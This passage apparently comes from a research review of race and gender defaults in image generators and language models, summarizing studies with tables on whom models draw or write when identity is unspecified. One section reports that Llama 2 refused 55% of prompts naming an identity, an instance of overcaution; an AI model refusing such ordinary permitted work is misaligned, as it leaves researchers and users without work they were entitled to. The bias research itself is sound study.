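Many image generators, including Stable Diffusion 2.1, use CLIP to interpret the prompt. In *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 136 prompts, generating 50 images for each. The basic prompt was "a front-facing photo of a person", and the others added a gender, a continent, a country or a combination of these.

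Ghosh and Caliskan measured the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for each picture of "a person" and each picture from another prompt, then averaged the 2,500 results. They didn't count how many of the people looked White or male.

| Pictures of "a person" compared with | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| A man | 0.64 |
| A woman | 0.59 |
| A person of nonbinary gender | 0.41 |
| A person from Europe | 0.71 |
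| A person from North America | 0.68 |
| A person from Africa | 0.41 |

When the researchers looked directly at the pictures of "a person", they also saw light-skinned people. The racial default was much stronger than the male one: the gap between Europe and Africa was six times the gap between men and women. The male default reversed for a few countries. For example, "a person from Egypt" was closer to a woman from Egypt (0.61) than to a man from Egypt (0.44).

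We can't tell from these averages what share of the 50 people were men. The averages also depend on everything else in the pictures, such as clothing and background, and on CLIP's biases. Ghosh and Caliskan argue that CLIP is a fair measure here because Stable Diffusion relies on it, but that reliance also makes it harder to separate Stable Diffusion's defaults from CLIP's.

### Whom newer systems draw

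Later studies instead count the people that image models draw. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) tested Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, as available in late January 2026. The prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Each model generated 400 images per prompt, 3,200 in all.

Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, tested eight models that anyone can download, four from Western and four from Chinese developers. Each model generated 1,000 faces from the prompt "A photorealistic portrait of a person, front-facing". Both studies used software to classify the faces by race and gender.

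| System | Women | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | 94% | 96% White, no Black people |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 29% | 97% White, 2% Black |
| SANA 1.5 (Nvidia) | 95% | Over 80% White, no Black people |
| Proteus | 3% | Over 80% White, 1% Black |
| Kolors (Kuaishou) | 46% | Over 80% White, under 1% Black |
| Hunyuan (Tencent) | 82% | About 90% Asian, under 1% Black |

When a prompt leaves the person unspecified, Gemini and SANA default to a young White woman, Proteus defaults to a White man, as GPT Image usually does, and Hunyuan defaults to a young Asian woman. More than 60% of SANA's faces were White girls or women whom the software classified as aged 10 to 19, though it often confused teenagers with young adults.

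Whether these shares are too high depends on the baseline. Wei and colleagues use the world population, which they estimate is about 11% White. Averaged over their eight models, 49% of faces were White, far above 11% but below the White share of the US population. FLUX, another Western model, comes closer to the US and European populations than to the world's. The 96% and 97% in the two commercial systems are well above all of these baselines.

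Image models from Chinese developers do not generally default to Chinese faces. Hunyuan does, but most of the others drew fewer Asian people than China's population would predict. Writing the prompt in Chinese raised the share of White faces in three of the four models, including Hunyuan.

The gender of the people drawn depends heavily on the prompt's wording. GPT Image drew men in 99% of its pictures of "a human being" and 64% of those of "a person", but only 28% of those of "someone". Kolors drew women 46% of the time in English and 0.3% of the time in Chinese, although the Chinese prompt didn't mention gender. A study that uses only one phrase could therefore find a male default, a female default or no default in the same system.

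Naming an emotion in the prompt also changes whom the models draw. When Wei and colleagues asked for "a sad person", the average share of men across the eight models rose from 58% to 74%. Asking for "a disgusted person" raised the White share from 49% to 81%.

In *EmergencyBias*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had seven models, including GPT Image 1.5 and a newer Gemini, draw emergencies such as an apartment fire or a fall on a subway platform. When gender and skin tone were not specified, 86% of the people in danger and 69% of the nearest bystanders were men. The gender imbalance was larger than in matching scenes without an emergency. Fewer than 7% of the people in either role had dark skin, but medium skin tones were more common than light ones. This fits the idea, drawn from the lens account, that defaults vary with the topic.

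### Women and Black people among the faces

To test both parts of the claim directly, one would ask an image model for "a woman" and count races, then ask for "a Black person" and count genders. Balestri and Wei et al. asked only for a person, but we can use their results to test both parts indirectly.

Balestri doesn't report what share of the women drawn for "a person" were White, but the totals set a minimum. Gemini drew 1,499 women and only 65 people of either gender whom the software did not label White. Even if all 65 were women, 96% of the women were White. The same calculation gives at least 89% for GPT Image. The software treats Latino people as a separate group, so the right US baseline is about 56%.

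These systems therefore draw White women when asked for women without further instructions. But at least 96% of the men GPT Image drew were also White, so its default is White for both women and men. The research on "person", "woman" and "man" in Common Crawl text found the same default.

The figures from Wei and colleagues provide more evidence on whether models treat "Black" as male. Four of their eight models drew hardly any Black people. For the other four, we can calculate the share of men among the Black people each model drew and compare it with the share among everyone else it drew.

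| Model | Black share of all faces | Men among Black faces | Men among other faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 9% | 77% | 63% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 14% | 96% | 81% |
| Qwen-Image | 20% | 91% | 86% |
| Wan2.1 | 20% | 68% | 49% |

All four models drew most Black people as men, and each drew Black people as men more often than it did people who weren't Black. The gap in Qwen-Image could easily be due to chance, but the gaps in the other three models are too large for that. Wan2.1 is the clearest case because it has no general male default. It drew slightly more women than men among people who weren't Black, but two thirds of the Black people it drew were men.

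This supports the claim that "Black" is read as male better than the trait counts in word embeddings did, but it isn't a direct test. A model that draws mostly men when it happens to make an unspecified person Black might draw a different mix when the prompt includes the word "Black". The comparison group also combines White, Asian and other people, so the table can't show whether Black faces are more often male than White ones.

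The same numbers show that unspecified women were less likely than men to be Black in all four models. In Wan2.1, 14% of the women and 26% of the men were Black. As with the trait counts, this isn't separate evidence. It could mean that the women were more often White or that they were more often Asian.

Wei and colleagues instead emphasize that young Black women and girls made up an average of 1.3% of the faces, compared with the 5.3% expected from the world population. Much of that shortfall arises because half of the models drew almost no Black people of either gender. The shortfall is evidence that Black women are missing, but it would look similar whether the models left out Black women in particular or Black people in general. Comparing men and women within each model distinguishes these possibilities.

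A generator's defaults probably come partly from its training data. Wei and colleagues cite a finding by Girrbach and colleagues that how people and descriptions occur together in captioned images predicts a substantial part of the bias in models trained on them. If most of the Black people in those images are men, a model could draw Black people mostly as men just by reproducing that proportion.

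### Judging race from a picture

People in generated pictures have no race of their own to report, so these studies measure how they look to a piece of software or to a viewer. Wei and colleagues checked this by having the eight models draw 40,000 people of specified race, gender and age. They then compared FairFace, the classifier they used, with DeepFace, which Balestri used. (The classifier and the set of photographs share a name because the same researchers made both.)

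| Accuracy on generated faces | FairFace | DeepFace |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 99% | 81% |
| Race, in four groups | 88% | 80% |

Balestri's figures are therefore less reliable. DeepFace's errors could not plausibly turn an even mix of women and men into Gemini's 94% women, but the racial figures are more doubtful because they fit poorly with the study's own measurements of skin tone. On the Monk scale, which runs from 1 for the lightest skin to 10 for the darkest, Gemini's pictures of "a person" averaged 5.1 and GPT Image's averaged 3.5. Some of the people DeepFace labeled White in Gemini's pictures may look Latina or mixed-race to many viewers.

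Balestri suggests another explanation, that Gemini often gives women blush and warm-toned makeup, which makes their skin measure darker. Lighting also distorts skin measurements, although the study corrected for it using each picture's background. Having people label a sample of the pictures could help settle the question.

People also have trouble telling some of these groups apart. Wei and colleagues showed 300 generated faces to 19 volunteers, whose labels matched the race in the prompt for 97% of Black faces, 96% of Asian faces and 89% of White faces. But the volunteers often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces, and they labeled Middle Eastern faces Indian more often than Middle Eastern. The researchers had already combined those three groups because FairFace was less accurate for Latino and Indian faces, and the volunteers' answers supported that choice.

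Whether "Black" leans male is easier to test than whether "woman" leans White. The first test only requires separating Black faces from others and men from women, which FairFace and human viewers do fairly well. The second requires separating White faces from Latino and Middle Eastern ones, and that boundary is much less clear.

FairFace could still inflate the number of Black men by mistaking Black women for men. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial software misclassified the gender of darker-skinned women more than 30% of the time. But FairFace's mistakes are too rare to explain the results here. In a test of 40,000 images, including 4,000 of Black women, it got the gender wrong about 320 times. Even if every mistake had been a Black woman classified as a man, it would have misclassified only 8% of the Black women. Correcting for that error rate would lower the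 male share of Wan2.1's Black faces from 68% to 65%. The main doubt is whether FairFace is as accurate when the prompt doesn't specify gender, since those faces may be more ambiguous.

### Prompts that change before the picture

Some commercial systems first pass the user's prompt to a language model, which expands or translates it, so the image model doesn't always receive the words the user typed. Users usually can't turn this step off, and the websites don't show the new wording, although programmers using the API can often retrieve it.

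Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, studied how language models rewrite users' prompts for DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5. They wrote 280 prompts for everyday scenes, such as "a living room", then translated them and added countries or regions, for a total of 8,960 prompts in 15 languages. The rewritten prompts for the United States were closest to those with no country specified. For non-Western countries, the language model added much more and reused a narrow set of stereotyped details across unrelated scenes.

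To test whether the rewriting affected the pictures, the researchers gave the original and rewritten prompts to two image models that don't rewrite prompts themselves. The prompts were in English and about the United States, Britain, Australia and India. Because each model received both versions, the researchers could attribute the added stereotypes to the new wording.

The study measured national stereotypes, not race or gender, but prompt rewriting could also create or hide racial and gender defaults. If a language model rewrote "a person" as "a man in his thirties beside a window", the image model would draw a man because the prompt asked for one, and the male default would come from the language model. A company could also use rewriting to vary the people in its pictures, and an audit would then miss a default in the image model.

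Balestri doesn't say whether the systems rewrote the four prompts. He speculates that Gemini draws so many women because Google overcorrected an earlier male bias, but he has no direct evidence. Rewriting could also explain why GPT Image switches from men to women when "a human being" becomes "someone", since a language model might expand the two phrases differently. Anyone repeating the audit could check this by saving the rewritten prompts and counting how many already specify a gender or a race.

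## What large language models write when race or gender is unspecified

Language models show signs of defaulting to White when they write freely about a person whose race is unspecified, but when a form makes them fill in the person's race, they choose White less often than expected from labor statistics. Their gender defaults vary, and some models lean female. Most of this evidence concerns people in general, so it bears only indirectly on whether models read "woman" as White and "Black" as male.

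### Stories about "someone"

A fairly direct test is to ask a model for a story about a person and see who appears in it. Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2024), in *We Don't Talk About That*, did this with the chat version of Meta's Llama 2 and with GPT-SW3, a model trained mainly on Swedish and English. Their prompts had the form "Write a story about someone going shopping", with either "someone" or "a person" as the subject. They collected 1,960 English texts and 1,020 Swedish ones.

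The researchers report that the unspecified person was typically a man, except in Llama, which used "she" disproportionately often. Sarah and John were by far the most common names in both models, which the researchers took as a sign that the characters were White Americans. Llama's default character therefore seems to be a White woman, as in some image generators.

Names are weak evidence of race here, though, because most Black Americans don't have distinctively Black names. If 14% of a model's female characters were Black, and such names were as common among them as among the New York children in Gaddis's data, fewer than 3% of the women would have a distinctively Black name. A model with no racial default could therefore still name many characters Sarah. Devinney and colleagues don't report what share of the characters were White by any other sign, such as descriptions of hair or skin.

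In the same project, the researchers also gave Llama 153 prompts about "a Black person". Counting the pronouns in its answers would show whether Llama tends to make that person a man, but the researchers analyzed themes and refusals instead. The count would have been difficult because Llama refused 55% of the prompts that named an identity, compared with 4% of those that did not. Among prompts that named only one identity, it refused those about race most often.

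### Comparing answers with and without a label

Another approach is to add a label to a prompt and measure how much the answer changes. If a model already assumes a speaker is White, adding that label should change the answer little. Tan and Lee (2025), in *Unmasking Implicit Bias*, tried this with five models: GPT-4o mini and small versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral.

The study used 100 scenarios in which one person, Alex, approaches another, Blake. In one, an employee asks a cautious supervisor for permission to present a project to senior managers. The model wrote Blake's reply, first with no identities given and then with labels for both people, such as "caucasian" for Alex and "hispanic" for Blake. Each scenario had 112 pairs of labels across all the types of identity in the study.

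A separate program turned each reply into a vector of 768 numbers. The distance between a labeled reply and the unlabeled one was

distance = 1 − cos(labeled reply, unlabeled reply)

Suppose the unlabeled reply has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the reply for two people labeled White and 0.88 with the reply for two people labeled African. The distances are 0.10 and 0.12, so the unlabeled reply is closer to the reply for the White pair. Tan and Lee averaged these distances over the scenarios and looked for the pair of labels with the lowest average.

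In three of the five models, the lowest pair for race was a White speaker addressing a White listener. For gender, it was a man addressing a man in two models and a woman addressing a man in two others. The default listener was therefore male, but the speaker, whose part the model was playing, had no clear default gender. The paper's summary describes the default persona as male, which is true only of the listener. In Gemma 2, the speaker's label affected the replies more than the listener's did, so the male result may rest on the smaller of the two effects.

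The White pair changed the conversation least in three of five models. This would almost never happen by chance if all 25 pairs of races were equally likely to have the smallest effect. However, labeling two people as the same race may change a conversation less than labeling them as different races, since the labels give the model no contrast to write about. If only the five same-race pairs could realistically have the smallest effect, the White pair would do so in at least three of five models about 6% of the time by chance. The five models also learned from overlapping text, which makes their agreement less surprising.

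The distances differed little, with a standard deviation typically between 0.01 and 0.02 within each type of identity. The ranking shows which label came closest but not whether it was much closer than the next one.

A low distance could mean that the model assumes a White speaker by default, or that "caucasian" adds little to its replies. A label such as "African" might lead it to mention a place or a tradition, while "caucasian" might not lead to any mention of race. In that case, the model would treat White people as unmarked in what it writes without assuming that an unlabeled person is White. "African" is also a poor equivalent for "Black" in an American setting, since it could suggest someone from another continent.

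Tan and Lee's study supports a White default for people in general. Because they varied race and gender separately, it can't show whether the default is stronger for women than for men, or whether "a Black person" is closer to "a Black man" than to "a Black woman".

### The trouble with writing "White"

Writers seldom use the word "White" to describe a person, which complicates any test that adds it to a sentence. Kohankhaki and colleagues found that the label can change a model's output in strange ways. They filled templates with labels for six racial groups and had models classify each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. For example, "A White cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics" is neutral whatever the label.

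The main measure was the share of a group's positive or neutral sentences that a model wrongly called negative, minus the average share for all six groups. For example, if the share was 12% for White and the average was 8%, the gap would be 4 points. In one of the three sets of templates, most models had a gap clearly above zero for White. Every model also wrongly called White sentences positive less often than average. Taken at face value, these results mean that the models were biased against White people.

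Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt this. They suspect that a phrase such as "White president" is unusual input for a model because its training text nearly always just has "president". Heterosexual people and men also usually go unmarked. The label "heterosexual" showed much the same pattern, and labels for men showed it somewhat less reliably.

The rarity explanation is plausible but unproven. Sentences labeled African American often showed the same pattern, even though writers mention that group's race frequently, so rarity can't explain every gap. A simpler possible explanation for why "White" sounds negative is that people who write "White man" or "White woman" are often discussing racism, crime or politics, so a model may have correctly learned the negative associations that *The Pile* reported for such phrases. To test the rarity explanation properly, Kohankhaki and colleagues would need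 to train a model on text that states everyone's race equally often, which would be very expensive.

The problem may be smaller in newer models. The largest difference between any two groups in the rate of wrongly negative answers, averaged over the three sets of templates, was about 21 points in the larger Llama 2 model tested and 2 points in Llama 3.

Naming a race can distort tests of whether a model reads "woman" as White. Suppose a researcher compares a model's answers about "a woman" with its answers about "a White woman" and "a Black woman". If "White" makes a sentence sound odd or hostile, the answers about "a White woman" will differ more from those about "a woman", even if the model assumes every unlabeled woman is White. The test would then understate the White default, or even indicate a Black one. Word embeddings have a related problem, because "Black" appears next to "woman"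 more often than "White" does.

Refusals add to the difficulty. Devinney and colleagues found that Llama 2 refused prompts combining a gender with "white" noticeably more often than prompts combining one with "Black". They suggest that naming a group that usually goes unnamed makes identity prominent in the prompt, a subject the model's developers had trained it to avoid.

This problem does not explain Tan and Lee's racial result. An odd-sounding label should have made the White replies less like the unlabeled ones, yet in three models they were the most similar. However, the label was "caucasian", which may have a different effect from "White".

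Kohankhaki and colleagues propose including the unlabeled version in such tests, for example by comparing "a CEO" with "a White CEO". They point out that text about "a CEO" covers a mixture of people, so it can't represent White CEOs alone. Adding men to the comparison would also help. If "White" changes the answers about "a woman" less than those about "a man", the oddness of the label is unlikely to be the reason, because both use the same label. The claim that "Black" is read as male is easier to test, since "Black man" and "Black woman" are both ordinary phrases.

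Cheng and colleagues also used explicit labels. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 2,700 self-descriptions of people from 15 combinations of race and gender, with prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." Their method assumes that White and male are the defaults, so the results are evidence of stereotypes but not of those defaults.

Their data could still help with a real test. A simple classifier was 96% accurate at identifying the group GPT-4 was describing, even after the researchers removed explicit references to race and gender. The model could be prompted to describe "a woman" to see which group the classifier picks. But GPT-4 wrote at length about heritage, hair and skin when the prompt named a minority group, so the classifier might label a description White only because it lacks these details.

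### A million and a half invented workers

The best evidence against a White default comes from *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which made models state a race. Four models invented more than 1.5 million people in 41 occupations. The prompt was "Generate a profile for:", followed by a job title and "in the United States". Each profile had to include a name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and short biography.

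Averaged over jobs and models, the White share was 31 percentage points below the share in US labor statistics and the Black share was 9 points below. The Hispanic share was 17 points above and the Asian share was 12 points above. The gaps were much larger for some jobs. Gemini made 99.9% of housekeepers Hispanic, and the share of biologists Mistral made Asian was 87 points above the real figure.

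Part of the White shortfall comes from how the statistics count people. The four gaps add up to −11 points. The models' shares total about 100%, because the models gave fewer than 1% of their workers more than one race, so the official shares must total about 111%. The excess is mostly Hispanic workers, whom the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts twice, as Hispanic and under a race, usually White. Counting them only as Hispanic, as the models do, would reduce the White shortfall to roughly 20 points, which is still far from what a White default would produce.

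The models' answers also varied surprisingly little. The table shows how often each model gave the most common gender and race in a typical job, and the estimated White shortfall for a job with a typical White share.

| Model | Most common gender | Most common race | White shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 99% | 79% | 24 points |
| Gemini 2.5 | 89% | 62% | 44 points |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100% | 97% | 18 points |
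| Mistral-medium | 100% | 86% | 35 points |

In the typical job, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every worker the same gender. The models seem to associate each job with a particular kind of person, who often belongs to a minority in the real workforce. DeepSeek, for example, overstated the share of librarians who are Asian by 82 percentage points. If the models simply defaulted to the largest group in each job, they would make the workers in most American jobs White.

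The results for gender are similar. In 27 of the 164 combinations of job and model, the model reversed the real gender majority, and in 20 of those it made a mostly male job mostly female. For example, 23% of US chefs are women, but all four models made most chefs women.

Asking the model to fill in an "ethnicity" field may be one reason for the shortage of White workers. Writers usually leave Whiteness unstated, so the ethnicities stated in a model's training text may overrepresent minorities. A model filling in the field could reproduce that imbalance even if it defaults to White people when the prompt doesn't ask for ethnicity. This would explain the surplus of Hispanic and Asian workers but not the shortage of Black workers, since writers often mention that a person is Black.

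The study doesn't report race and gender together because the labor statistics it used don't either. The profiles are public, so anyone could calculate what share of the women are White and what share of the Black workers are men, but the results could be misleading. GPT-4 placed Black people mainly in a few jobs, such as security guard and bus driver. If it also makes nearly all security guards men, most of its Black workers could be men because of their jobs, even if the model doesn't associate being Black with being male. Comparing women with men in the same job would avoid this problem, but in three of the four models, almost everyone in most jobs is the same gender. Only Gemini's profiles are varied enough to make the comparison practical.

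### What models assume about the user

Models may also have a default identity for the user. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) tested whether hints about a user's identity change the films a model recommends. The simulated user never stated a race, gender or age, but might mention a Kwanzaa celebration or ask about playground games. After five exchanges, the user asked for five films. The researchers compared the answers with those from a matching conversation without hints. They used 50 scenarios and five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

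Hints that the user was Black changed the recommendations of all five models, while hints that the user was White changed none. This would happen if the models already assumed a White user, or if the White hints were weaker or less distinctive. Llama 3's recommendations changed with both male and female hints, so it showed no comparable default for men.

Yan and colleagues then combined hints about race and gender. GPT-4o labeled whether each recommended film was strongly associated with a race or a gender. The table shows how the share of such films in Llama's lists differed from the share in conversations without hints.

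| Hints about the user | Films associated with a race | Films associated with a gender |
|---|---|---|
| Black, female | +22 points | +3 points |
| Black, male | 0 | +14 |
| Asian, female | +12 | +14 |
| Asian, male | −1 | +11 |
| White, female | −5 | +8 |
| White, male | −9 | +12 |

A difference of 22 points is about one extra film in a list of five. Llama added films associated with a race only when the other hints were female, and it added the most for Black women. Replacing White hints with Black ones changed the result by 26 points when the other hints were female and by 10 points when they were male.

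This result fits poorly with the idea that "Black" suggests a man. If the racial hints had led Llama to treat the user as a Black man, adding male hints should not have removed the effect of race. But the films available could explain the result without any assumption about the user. Female hints might lead a model to list dramas such as *The Color Purple*, which counts as associated with Black culture, while male hints might lead it to fill the list with action films. A list of five films also leaves little room for both kinds of association.

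The result may not generalize either. None of the other four models showed a statistically significant interaction between race and gender. Across all models and all pairs of race, gender and age, only 12 of 405 such tests were significant after correction for multiple testing.

When a conversation contained two kinds of hints, the change inside the model was partly a weighted sum of the changes each kind produced alone. In the three models where the researchers compared the effects on recommendations, the combined effect was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the separate effects. So these models do represent both parts of "Black woman", although their answers don't fully reflect them.

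*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) found little sign that models assign a race or gender to users who give no hints. When such a user asked "What is my race?", or asked for books about people from their background, the models tended not to name a group. The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal vectors, to identify the user's group. In conversations without hints, the probes kept predicting "no information" for OLMo 2 and mostly did so for Llama 3.1, but their predictions for Gemma 2 became more random as the conversation went on.

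These probes could easily miss a default, because the researchers trained the "no information" category on introductions in which the user stated no identity. If a model represents every such user as White, its vectors for those introductions will reflect that, and the probe will learn to label it "no information". The models' answers are better evidence, but a model can leave a user's race unstated and still recommend films as if the user were White.

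In Gemma 2, the share of conversations in which the probes identified the user as Asian rose from 7.4% to 98.8% when the user mentioned things stereotypically associated with Asian people. If these models do assume a White user, a few remarks about food or hobbies may be enough to change that assumption.

### Has later training changed the defaults?

A chat model starts as a base model that learns to predict text, much of it from the web. Developers then train it to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers. This further training could weaken or reverse a default the model learned earlier.

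Gender provides the clearest hint that this has happened. In vectors learned from web text, "person" is closer to words for men than to words for women. Yet Llama 2's chat version favors "she" for a person of unspecified gender, and Gemini 2.5 wrote 85% of software developers and 78% of engineers as women, compared with real figures of 20% and 15%. Training on text about actual engineers probably wouldn't produce those numbers.

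van der Linden and colleagues suggest that Google's efforts to increase diversity explain Gemini's results. They cite Google's own account of a 2024 episode in which Gemini's image generator drew people of color as Nazi soldiers. That account concerns images, so it is only indirect evidence about the text model. They also argue that the patterns all four models share probably come from similar training text. But all four are finished commercial models whose developers trained them further, often with similar aims, so the second stage could equally have produced the shared patterns.

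The racial default seems to have persisted through later training in some settings. Llama 2's characters still had names typical of White Americans after its gender default had apparently reversed. This may be because developers and their testers notice "he" in every story more easily than the absence of any mention of race.

None of these studies compares a base model with its own chat version, which would be needed to separate the effects of pretraining from those of chat tuning. Meta released both versions of Llama 2, so the comparison is possible. A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, but both versions could continue the same opening, such as "A woman walked into the shop."

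To test whether "Black" is read as male, researchers could have a model continue "A Black person walked into the shop" and compare the results with continuations of "A White person walked into the shop". Pronouns would usually show the character's gender. With 1,000 continuations of each, a difference of about five percentage points in the share of men would be statistically detectable. Testing whether "woman" is read as White is harder because many continuations would never indicate the woman's race. Researchers would have to ask readers to judge it from names and descriptions, let them answer "can't tell", and repeat the test with "a man".
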